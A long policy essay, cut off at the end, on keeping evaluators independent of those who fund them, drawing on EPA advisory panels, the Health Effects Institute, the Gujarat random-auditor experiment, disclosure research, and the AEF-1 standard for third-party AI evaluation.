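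A better argument for Pruitt's position is that if EPA staff tend to fund scientists who already think pollution is more harmful than industry does, the grants could produce a committee with that opinion even if every member is honest. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that technology companies select sympathetic researchers in much the same way. The EPA could have checked its committees for this selection bias by comparing the advice of grant holders with that of other academics on the same committees.

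Excluding grant holders also means losing expertise. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarizes two reasons given in briefs filed in the lawsuits. Competition for grants is tough, so the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields. The EPA also directs its grants toward new environmental questions, so the people it funds become the specialists on those subjects. An agency would have the same problem if it funded most of the research on errors in benefits algorithms and then refused to hear from anyone it had funded.

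A dispute over soot gives some idea of what can happen when such experts leave. In October 2018, the EPA disbanded the panel on airborne particles from which it had removed Adams. The following year, former members met with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. They recommended lowering the annual limit for fine particles from 12 micrograms per cubic meter to between 8 and 10. Most members of the official clean air committee advised keeping it at 12, and the EPA did so in 2020. Under the next president, the agency lowered the limit to 9.

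The two groups considered much the same research, so the choice of advisers evidently affected the advice. Grants may have had little to do with it, because the two groups differed in expertise as well as funding, the EPA had chosen the official committee, and the former panel members had just lost their positions.

### Changing the committees without a ban

Presidents have since replaced the EPA's advisers without a rule about grants. The Biden administration dismissed the members of the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in 2021, and the second Trump administration did the same in January 2025. The EPA said the second dismissal would reverse the politicization of both bodies under Biden. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argued that the two dismissals were entirely different, because Biden was undoing appointments made under an exclusion that courts had found illegal.

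*Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that in March 2026, EPA head Lee Zeldin appointed a new clean air committee with no academic researchers, although many had been nominated. Academics usually make up most of the committee. *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (EPA, 2026) lists seven members, including employees of the steelmaker Nucor and a maker of carbon black, two state regulators, and the consultant Tony Cox as chair. Cox had led the official committee during the dispute over soot.

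The new Science Advisory Board is less one-sided. Of its 37 members, 21 (57%) are academics and five represent industry, according to Bloomberg Tax's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). The academic share is higher than in March 2018 but well below the 77% of January 2017. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) lists the industry members' employers as Chemours, Corteva, Dow and ExxonMobil.

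A third committee, on children's health, has been empty since its members' terms ended in February 2026. Its former members asked Zeldin to restore it in a September 30 letter, *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children’s Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026).

Borst (2026), in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits*, reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Protection Network are bringing dismissed members of the clean air and children's health committees back together outside the government. The new clean air group plans to do the same work as the official one. It can publish whatever it likes, but the law requires the EPA to explain itself only when it disagrees with the official committee. The move also replaces one possible source of influence on the members with another, because the group's sponsors campaign for stronger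 environmental protection.

For a government AI program, who appoints the evaluators therefore matters at least as much as the eligibility rules. An agency that picks its own review panel can follow every rule on grants and still choose people who will approve of its algorithm.

### Funding research from both sides

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) takes money from both the regulator and the industry it regulates. In the late 1970s, the EPA and the car companies did not trust each other's research on exhaust fumes. HEI's slides trace its 1980 launch to talks between the EPA's head and industry chief executives. By 1986, the institute's funders were the EPA and 24 vehicle and engine makers, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986).

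The institute separates its sponsors from the research in several steps. The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors must agree on the institute's board of directors, so neither side can fill it with its own friends. The board then appoints a Research Committee without asking the sponsors. That committee chooses the studies through open competition, and university scientists carry them out.

The people who picked a study would naturally like it to succeed, so the Health Effects Institute has a separate Review Committee examine the results. The institute publishes all results, positive or negative, with the committee's commentary, which leaves sponsors no step at which to block a finding they dislike.

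The Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy lets sponsors' employees sit on groups that advise the institute on subjects such as new fuels, provided those groups have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. Companies can therefore contribute their knowledge of engines without deciding a study's conclusions. The institute's board also checks the disclosures of people it considers for the Research and Review Committees.

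### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test involved a study it had not commissioned. In 1993, researchers led by Douglas Dockery at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years in six American cities. After accounting for smoking and other differences, they found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. The EPA relied heavily on this work when it proposed its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but the researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality.

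In 1997, Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the original records without making them public. The team also examined a larger study that used American Cancer Society data.

Krewski's team first audited the data by comparing samples of the computer files with the original questionnaires and death certificates. The files were mostly accurate, but a programming error had cut short the follow-up of some people in the Six Cities study, losing about 1% of the total observation time. Correcting the error made little difference. The team's own estimate of the gap in death rates was 28%, close to Harvard's 26%.

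The team then analyzed the data in other ways, including with different statistical models and adjustments for exposure to dust and fumes at work. The link between pollution and death remained. It was stronger among people with less education, a pattern the original researchers had not reported. In the Cancer Society data, sulfur dioxide, another pollutant, was also associated with death, and adjusting for it weakened the link between fine particles and death.

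These results, published in 2000, gave neither sponsor everything it might have wanted. Carmakers and the EPA had both helped pay for a report that supported the case against pollution from burning fuel but complicated the EPA's case against fine particles in particular. This is moderate evidence that the design works, because HEI published unwelcome findings and kept both sponsors. It is better than most evidence of that kind because the team checked the records themselves. But a reanalysis cannot correct every flaw in the original data. With only six cities, the Six Cities study could not easily separate the effects of different pollutants.

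The reanalysis did not settle the political argument. The EPA had already set its limits in 1997, three years before the results came out. In 2013, a House committee subpoenaed the agency for the data, and in 2018 Pruitt proposed restricting the EPA's use of studies whose data were not public. His successor finalized a version of that rule in January 2021, and a court threw it out weeks later. Some critics wanted to examine the records themselves and would not accept even an independent audit.

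### Whether the joint funding still works

HEI remains productive. It has funded more than 280 projects and published more than 200 comprehensive reports, according to an EPA grant page. Its *HEI Annual Report 2025* acknowledges sponsors in government and industry, and describes eight new reports from the institute's main program and a research plan that runs to 2030. The institute's *HEI Energy Publishes Two Investigator Reports* lists further research published in 2026.

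Some of the institute's recent findings are awkward for its sponsors. One study suggested that national limits on tailpipe emissions had probably helped reduce harm to newborns, which supports rules that cost carmakers money. An affiliate, HEI Energy, lists ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and the oil services company Halliburton among its sponsors, alongside the EPA. One of its studies found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around research sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another was more favorable to the industry, suggesting that Colorado's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit exposures that could harm health. These examples come from the institute's own account of its work, so they are evidence that it publishes some unwelcome results, but weaker evidence that it publishes all of them.

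The main weakness of joint funding is that it needs both funders. In July 2025, the EPA announced that it was closing its research office, which makes the government's long-term support for outside research look less secure. If the EPA stopped paying, HEI could keep its committees and publication rules, but industry would be its main funder, and the EPA might have little reason to trust it. The public, including people who live beside highways, also has a stake in the research but no formal say in who sits on the board.

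### The FDA's university centers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken nearly the opposite approach to Pruitt's by paying universities to work closely with it. In 2011, it began funding Centers of Excellence in Regulatory Science and Innovation, starting with the University of Maryland and Georgetown University. Later centers include one run by Yale and the Mayo Clinic. The FDA funds them through cooperative agreements, a type of grant in which FDA scientists take part in the work.

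AI is one of the FDA's research priorities, and the agency has authorized more than 1,000 medical devices that use it. A professor at one of the centers could help the FDA develop a test for software that reads X-rays, and later have to judge whether the agency was right to authorize a product that passed it. She would be evaluating both her funder's decision and her own test.

The centers handle this partly through disclosure. In their papers, they typically acknowledge the FDA's money and state that the views are not necessarily the agency's, but the FDA remains their funder. Federal conflict-of-interest rules for health research also apply, without changing the source of funding. These rules mainly cover personal income from companies and do not treat a lab's dependence on an agency as a conflict.

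Even so, FDA funding has not stopped all researchers from publishing findings that reflect poorly on the agency. In 2017, Joseph Ross, a leader of the Yale–Mayo center, and his colleagues published a study of 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They found that 71 (32%) later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety announcement. These problems were more common among products approved close to the agency's deadline. The center continued to receive FDA support. Ross also had research money from other sources, so he may have had less to fear than a colleague who depended entirely on the FDA.

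The conflict would be sharper if the FDA asked a center to evaluate the agency's own AI. In June 2025, the FDA introduced Elsa, an AI tool that helps its staff read and summarize documents. A center that evaluated Elsa would depend on the agency it was evaluating for its funding and probably for the data, and might have FDA scientists on the research team.

### When the government runs the system

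Several parts of HEI's design would suit government AI. A body that funds evaluations of risk scores could have one committee choose the studies and another review them, and it could commit, before any results were known, to publishing all of them. The proposed clearinghouse for AI evaluations could adopt the same rules.

The Six Cities audit may be even more useful as a model. Child-welfare records are at least as sensitive as health records, and a county cannot publish them so that critics can check an evaluation. But it could let an outside team compare the evaluator's files with the original records, correct mistakes and try other methods. In Allegheny County, the Carnegie Mellon researchers did not learn that their files contained errors until the county told them. An auditor with access to the original records might have found the errors sooner and could also have checked the county's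 figures.

The joint funding is harder to copy. It works for HEI because the EPA and the carmakers want different things. The EPA doesn't sell cars and has no obvious reason to hide the harm exhaust does. But a county that has bought a risk score wants to hear that the score works, and so does the company that sold it. If they split the cost of an evaluation, the funding would look balanced even though both funders wanted the same result.

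A closer equivalent would pair the agency with a funder that has a reason to look for failures, such as a legislature's audit office or an organization that represents the families being scored. Both would have to agree on the evaluator's board, as the EPA and the carmakers do at HEI, but the agency would still control the records.

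## Separating who pays from who chooses the evaluator

An agency and its supplier could instead pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. The best test of that idea comes from western India, where factory owners used to hire the people who measured their pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits to the state's pollution control board. Most of the plants discussed here hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample air and wastewater, and report the readings.

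The system had several conventional safeguards. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors often did not take all the samples they reported.

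Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

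1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
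4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the recheck for each pollutant and dividing it by the standard deviation of the rechecks. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings matched the rechecks exactly scored zero. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they could not compete for these audits and had no clients among the plants they visited.

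### Effects on the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors had not known their readings could be rechecked. They had reported 93% of readings for particulates (soot and dust) as within the legal limit, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant would pass without drawing attention.

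| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all readings within the limit: audits minus rechecks | 29 points | 5 points |
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

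The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and the understatement of pollution by nearly 70%. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their readings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. This is a bigger drop than it sounds, because a standard deviation for one common measure of organic waste in water was nearly seven times the legal limit. The reduction was in water pollution (0.30). The estimate for air was small (0.05) and could easily be chance, although *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' own research network, J-PAL, credits the reform with a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants". Capping the readings of a few extremely dirty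 plants shrinks the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The board mostly saved its closure warnings and power cuts for plants that exceeded the limit many times over, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. An honest evaluation of a government algorithm would probably have the same limitation, because an agency has little reason to fix a bad system if nobody will penalize it for the result.

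More government inspections did not achieve as much. The same team's *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to the study's funder, describes a parallel experiment in which recently retired board staff helped raise inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no clear fall in pollution.

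The experiment also had a conflict of interest. The economists who designed the reform evaluated it themselves, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) describes Hardik Shah, then an administrator at the pollution board, as one of the study's principal investigators. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programs, paid for part of this one. The developer effect found in school programs is a reason to discount the result somewhat. But plants were assigned to the new system at random, and the key readings came from colleges that had no part in designing the reform. Even if the team had exaggerated by the same ratio as the education developers, false reports would still have fallen by nearly half.

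Audited companies still choose their own auditors almost everywhere, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no market where they did not, so the result matters even if it seems obvious that auditors lie for the people who hire them. The study also measured how much this arrangement distorted the reports, which no one could learn from the complaints of regulators and plants.

### Why nobody knows which change did the work

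Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show what any one change would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test the parts separately. They also expected some parts to fail without the others. If auditors are paid from a central pool but plants still choose them, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. If a lottery assigns the auditors but nobody rechecks their work, a plant can bribe the auditor it is assigned. Without rechecks, an auditor may also accept a higher fee without doing better work.

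In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems over the two years, and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system than at one in the old system. This suggests that the new system did not work merely by attracting more honest firms or by making firms rich enough to do better work everywhere.

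The bonus probably helped. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants in the new system when the bonus began at the start of 2010, but did not jump at the other plants. The researchers also reassigned auditors that January, which could explain part of the increase. The rechecks may have helped too, because at plants that still hired their own auditors, audit firms reported more accurately after one of their clients had received a surprise visit.

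A government that copies only the lottery is therefore copying something the experiment did not test.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat has come close to doing that. The pollution board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it took effect only in January 2015 because the High Court, which had created the audit system, had to agree to any change. Since March 2015, according to J-PAL, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, so neither auditors nor officials have any say in the assignments. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice in which the board was still planning to allot auditors by "randomization".

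The central pool has not continued in its original form, and plants now pay for their audits at a fixed price. This removes much of the problem because they can no longer shop around for a cheap, lenient report, but the plant still pays the auditor.

The rechecks fared worse. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* said that the new guidelines required the board to have auditors' work double-checked. Yet in 2019, 3ie found that officials were still reading the reports themselves instead of sending academics to the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspected that the cause might be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The researchers' three policy recommendations did not include the accuracy bonus.

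In a 2022 review, India's national auditor, the CAG, also described the board as scrutinizing the reports itself. According to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*, the CAG complained that the reports were not public and left out chimney emissions data. Nobody seems to have measured whether the reduced version of the reform still makes auditors honest, and the rechecks that would have provided the data are missing.

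Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but had changed nothing by 2019. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that use a "random assignment method" to match auditors with projects. The rules also bar auditors from checking their own work or that of companies in which they have a financial interest. In June 2026, the environment minister was promoting the audits as a way to improve compliance, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

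The national rules also have gaps. They leave fees to later guidelines, and they list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's duties, which is hard to reconcile with choosing auditors by lottery. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government official's, the official's counts as final. That may be reasonable for a private factory, but it would defeat the purpose of evaluating the government's own software.

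### Commissioned trials in education

Education has a less strict version of the same separation. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity founded in 2011 with a £125 million government grant, pays for trials of teaching programs in English schools. Each program's developers deliver it, but the foundation appoints a separate evaluator, often a university, from an approved panel. The evaluator publishes a protocol in advance that names the main test and the planned analysis, and the foundation publishes the results whatever they are.

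In the United States, the National Center for Education Evaluation has done similar work on federal programs. It is part of the Education Department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, whose director can by law publish reports without the education secretary's approval. In April 2017, two months after the voucher advocate Betsy DeVos became secretary, the center published an evaluation that found a federal voucher program in Washington, DC, had lowered students' math scores. This is moderate evidence that the arrangement protects findings, because the evaluators were judging a program that the head of their own department favored.

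In *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019), Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined 141 trials commissioned by the two bodies, involving more than 1.2 million students. On average, the programs raised results by 0.06 standard deviations. The typical 95% confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a trial that found the average effect would be compatible with anything from a slight harm (−0.09) to a substantial benefit (0.21).

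Independent evaluation may partly explain why the average effect was only 0.06. Independent evaluators can't bury a bad result or switch to an easier test after seeing the data, and both restrictions should make reported effects smaller. But the average would also be small if the programs were weak. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis suggest that the research behind the programs may have been unreliable, or that the programs may have turned sound research into poor teaching. They add that the trials may not have been sensitive enough to detect real benefits.

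The evaluators' independence probably doesn't fully explain the small average effect. If developers had run these trials and inflated the results by the ratio found for American school programs, the average would have been about 0.10, still small. We can't tell from an average across different programs whether the effects are small because the evaluators were honest or because the programs were disappointing. The ratio avoids this problem because it came from studies of the same programs.

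In Gujarat, the colleges could measure chimney emissions, so the researchers knew the independent auditors were more accurate and not just harsher. No instrument can measure the true effect of a phonics course or a child-neglect score.

### The proposed clearinghouse for AI

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a similar separation for AI testing in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on September 28, 2026. They complain that claims about the safety of AI systems rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors the companies select. They want a federal clearinghouse to stand between AI developers and auditors.

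The memo makes four main recommendations. Congress would create the clearinghouse, giving the government direct oversight of AI auditing firms. Auditors would need formal accreditation against minimum standards. An opt-in fee on the industry would finance the system and help new auditing firms enter the market. And the clearinghouse would assign auditors to audits, so that a developer could not pick a friendly auditor.

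Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight to testing by a federal agency because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. They hope private auditors would be harder to influence.

| | Gujarat experiment | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Firms certified by the state board | Firms accredited against minimum standards |
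| Who assigns the auditor | Researchers, by lottery | The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary |
| Where the money comes from | A central pool raised for the study | An opt-in industry fee |
| Who watches the auditors | Engineering colleges, through surprise rechecks | The government, through oversight of auditing firms |
| Whether the audited party can stay out | Not legally, though about three in ten plants filed no report | The fee is voluntary |

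The clearinghouse most closely matches Gujarat's system in how it would assign auditors, which is also where it would improve most on current practice. A neutral body could choose auditors at random, in turn, or by their fit for the work. But if the method relies on judgment, companies can lobby whoever makes the choice, a risk Gujarat's software avoids.

Gujarat's experience supports accreditation less than the other elements. The state already required auditors to meet technical standards and renew their certificates, yet these certified auditors filed false reports. Accreditation shows that a firm can do the work, but confirming that it did requires checking the finished audit. None of the memo's four main recommendations concerns rechecking audits or paying auditors for accuracy, though the government's oversight of auditing firms could include both.

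The biggest risk in Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan is that the fee is voluntary. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were the ones avoiding audits, even though they could be closed for it. A company that expects a bad report has even more reason to stay away when joining is optional. The plan would work much better if governments refused to buy AI from companies that had not joined.

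A badly designed system could also make matters worse by giving weak evaluations official approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Before the reform in Gujarat, a plant could buy a certificate of compliance for less than it cost to measure its pollution.

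### A university evaluates an agency's algorithm

The clearinghouse is meant for companies that develop AI. In a government AI program, the agency may be the party with something to hide, so it has to give up control as well.

Suppose a state labor department uses software to flag possibly fraudulent unemployment claims, and the legislature wants a university to find out how often the software is wrong. At present, the department would probably choose the university, sign the contract and pay it. Under the Gujarat design, the legislature's audit office would hold the pool. Every agency that bought high-stakes AI would pay a fixed percentage of the contract price into the pool when it signed, before anyone knew the results.

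The audit office would keep a list of qualified university teams, remove any with ties to the department or the software company, and choose one of the rest at random. It would also set the fee and the main measures in advance, as the education funders do. The team might then check a random sample of 1,000 flagged claims to see how many were legitimate.

A university in another state would recheck 200 of the 1,000 claims without seeing the first team's answers. It would be barred from the state's first-round evaluations, just as the colleges in Gujarat could not audit the plants they visited. If the first team had found 10% of those 200 claims legitimate and the second team found 30%, the audit office would know that at least one team had made a serious error. The law would have to require the department to give both teams the original files.

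An accuracy bonus would work for a count like this one, but it would work badly for a question such as whether the software treats claimants fairly, because it would pay the first team to guess what the second team thinks. Rechecks also can't fix an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Both teams could agree on the number of false flags and still miss that many honest people gave up their claims after being flagged. The audit office, not the department, should therefore choose the measures.

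### Objections to a pool and a lottery

A lottery needs enough evaluators to draw from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the sample in the first year, and the new system didn't have enough plants for all the firms that wanted to join. A state might find only three university teams able to evaluate fraud software. The department would soon know all three, and each would expect to be drawn again, so an agency could still win them over by offering them other work. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, an account of a panel held by an AI governance group, calls the field of AI assurance "dramatically under-resourced" but adds that capable independent assessors already exist.

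Several states could share one list, which would bring in more teams and make each team less dependent on any one agency. Steady funding would also help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that these assessments have relied on philanthropy, which is unpredictable. A university is unlikely to hire permanent staff for evaluations that a foundation may stop funding next year. Gujarat attracted its auditors by paying nearly twice the going rate.

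Random choice could also waste expertise. The best team for a child-welfare tool might lose the draw to one that has only studied tax software, and a team that has spent a year learning a county's records would have to hand over to a new one. The audit office could reduce this waste by drawing only among teams with experience of the subject and assigning them for several years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. But a team that stays for five years has more time to become friendly with the agency.

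The Education Endowment Foundation avoids the problem by choosing evaluators on merit. That is probably fine for a funder that can accept a failed program, but it would be a poor arrangement for a labor department that has already told the press how much fraud its software will catch.

The strongest objection to pooled funding is that the government still supplies the money and can withdraw it. In February 2025 the Trump administration canceled 89 contracts at the Institute of Education Sciences, which it valued at $881 million, and the next month it laid off about 90% of the institute's staff. The institute had rules that let it publish unwelcome results, but those rules could not protect its funding.

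A fee on each contract would be harder to cut than a yearly budget, since it would rise and fall with the government's purchases of AI. An endowment would be safer still. The English foundation received its £125 million at the start and could spend it over many years without asking ministers to approve each trial. But endowments run down, and in 2022 the foundation needed another £137 million, which came from the government.

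## Rules on disclosure, recusal and incompatible roles

A state that cannot draw evaluators by lottery from a pool will keep choosing its evaluators itself. It can still make rules about their other ties, and these rules vary widely in strength.

Suppose a professor once consulted for the company that sold a state its benefits chatbot, and the state now wants her to help evaluate the chatbot. A disclosure rule, the weakest kind, lets her do the work if she declares the consulting. A recusal rule requires her to withdraw from decisions or votes in which she has a conflict of interest, so she could tell the team how chatbots tend to fail but could not vote on its conclusions. A waiting period would keep her off the team until, say, two years after the consulting ended. The strongest rule makes the two roles incompatible, so nobody with a tie to the supplier may evaluate the chatbot. If the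 state applied that rule to whole universities, a colleague's contract with the supplier would disqualify her too.

Disclosure is popular because it excludes nobody. The Academic Society for Competition Law, a large international body of scholars, lets members with corporate funding speak and publish anywhere if they declare it. Giorgio Monti, who chaired the committee that drafted the policy, told ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that disclosure is "the only rule that the declaration has". His committee's survey found that very few countries had any disclosure rules for academics, so even this rule would be an advance in many places.

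### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is also the rule that researchers have tested most. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate how much money was in jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for closer estimates. Each had an adviser who studied the jar up close and suggested a figure.

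Some advisers earned more when their estimator was accurate. Others earned more when their estimator guessed high, which gave them a conflict of interest. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers learned about the conflict.

| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

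Estimators who knew about the conflict distrusted the advice more, guessing about $6 below it, compared with $3 for those who did not know. But disclosure also led the advisers to raise their figures by $4, more than the estimators' extra discount. Jar by jar, the estimators who knew were less accurate, and they earned less money while their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisers may have felt it was acceptable to mislead an estimator who had been warned, and they may have raised their figures to offset the discount they expected estimators to apply.

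The student advisers, unlike an academic evaluator, had no reputation to protect, and nobody could check their advice or punish them for it. In a similar 2009 experiment by Bryan Church and Xi Kuang, people could penalize a biased adviser, and disclosure combined with the threat of a penalty reduced the bias. A university evaluator faces a similar threat if a second team can examine the data, but mostly does not if the records are confidential.

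Sunita Sah and Loewenstein also found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led more of them to refuse. A disclosure rule might therefore deter a professor from consulting for an AI company, but it will have less effect on ties she can't avoid, such as her university's computing deal with the same company.

Disclosure can increase the pressure to follow advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of a conflict trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The effect weakened when they could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser. A county official meeting the professor who built the county's risk score could easily feel the same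 pressure, so it would probably be better for her to read about the professor's interest in a public register beforehand.

### Whether readers know how much to discount

Readers of a published evaluation have more time to think than people facing an adviser, but they still have to decide how much a tie matters. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in 2012 by sending 269 American physicians summaries of invented drug trials. When a summary named a company as the funder, the odds that physicians would prescribe the drug were about half what they were for a trial with public funding. Physicians marked down rigorous company trials as much as sloppy ones, so the disclosure did not help them tell good research from bad.

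Readers seem to react less to disclosures in their ordinary work. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures and others did not. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. The reviewers may have judged each paper on its merits, or they may not have known how to use the information.

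Experts may also be too trusting of people in their own field. In the *ProMarket* interview, Andy Shi describes a study by Barrios and colleagues that showed economists and members of the American public descriptions of papers with possible conflicts. Economists discounted a conflicted paper less when it was in their own specialty, and the public discounted it most. This may be because people find it hard to believe a colleague is biased, or because specialists can check the argument themselves. Magali Eben of the University of Glasgow, who helped write the competition lawyers' policy, said her experience was the opposite, because she knows her field well enough to suspect ties that authors have left out.

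These studies suggest that disclosure is useful mainly when it prompts someone to take further action, such as rechecking the data. Monti, who defends outside funding, agrees that safeguards "need to be richer than just disclosure". He mentions a Dutch rule that requires academics to publish their findings, including those a funder dislikes.

### What AEF-1 requires

The best-known attempt to write such rules for AI is AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation of an AI system independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, helped write the standard, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio, a forum member that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, has explained how it applies the standard.

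Section 2.2 of AEF-1 states that the company "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This is the strongest kind of rule, because a company's own subsidiary could not satisfy it.

The standard relies more on disclosure for other ties. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator. A checklist item covers whether anyone on the evaluation works "simultaneously" for the company or its direct competitors.

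Evaluators can take money from the companies they assess. SecureBio, for example, sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It discloses whether they paid and never accepts payment that depends on the result.

SecureBio controls the methods, analysis and wording of its public reports. A company sees each report in advance and can point out confidential information, but it may not remove a finding for being unfavorable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redaction affects its conclusions. Brandenburg and Barnett want much the same limits on Australian agencies, and the agency that edited Brandenburg's paper would have broken nearly all of them.

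In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside an AI company with access like that of its staff. More than 100 people, including Daniel Ho and Joy Buolamwini, have signed it in a personal capacity. Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and they should have legal protection against retaliation and funding they can count on after an unflattering report. These conditions are stricter than disclosure, but they are a non-binding request to companies.

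### The ties that AEF-1 misses

Joe Bak-Coleman, who has also studied company ties in social media research, doubts that the forum's members are independent. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps connections among AI companies, charities and the evaluators. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that the charities fund the evaluators, and that staff move among all three. He drew the map with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors. The map does not show that any of these ties changed a report.

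People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, and he published a second set of criticisms on December 3. His best point is that AEF-1's employment question covers only evaluators who currently work for the company. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. *PNAS*, a leading scientific journal, treats a competing interest as relevant for 48 months.

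| Kind of tie | Example | Where the tie was public |
|---|---|---|
| Job talks | One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there | The disclosures in METR's assessment |
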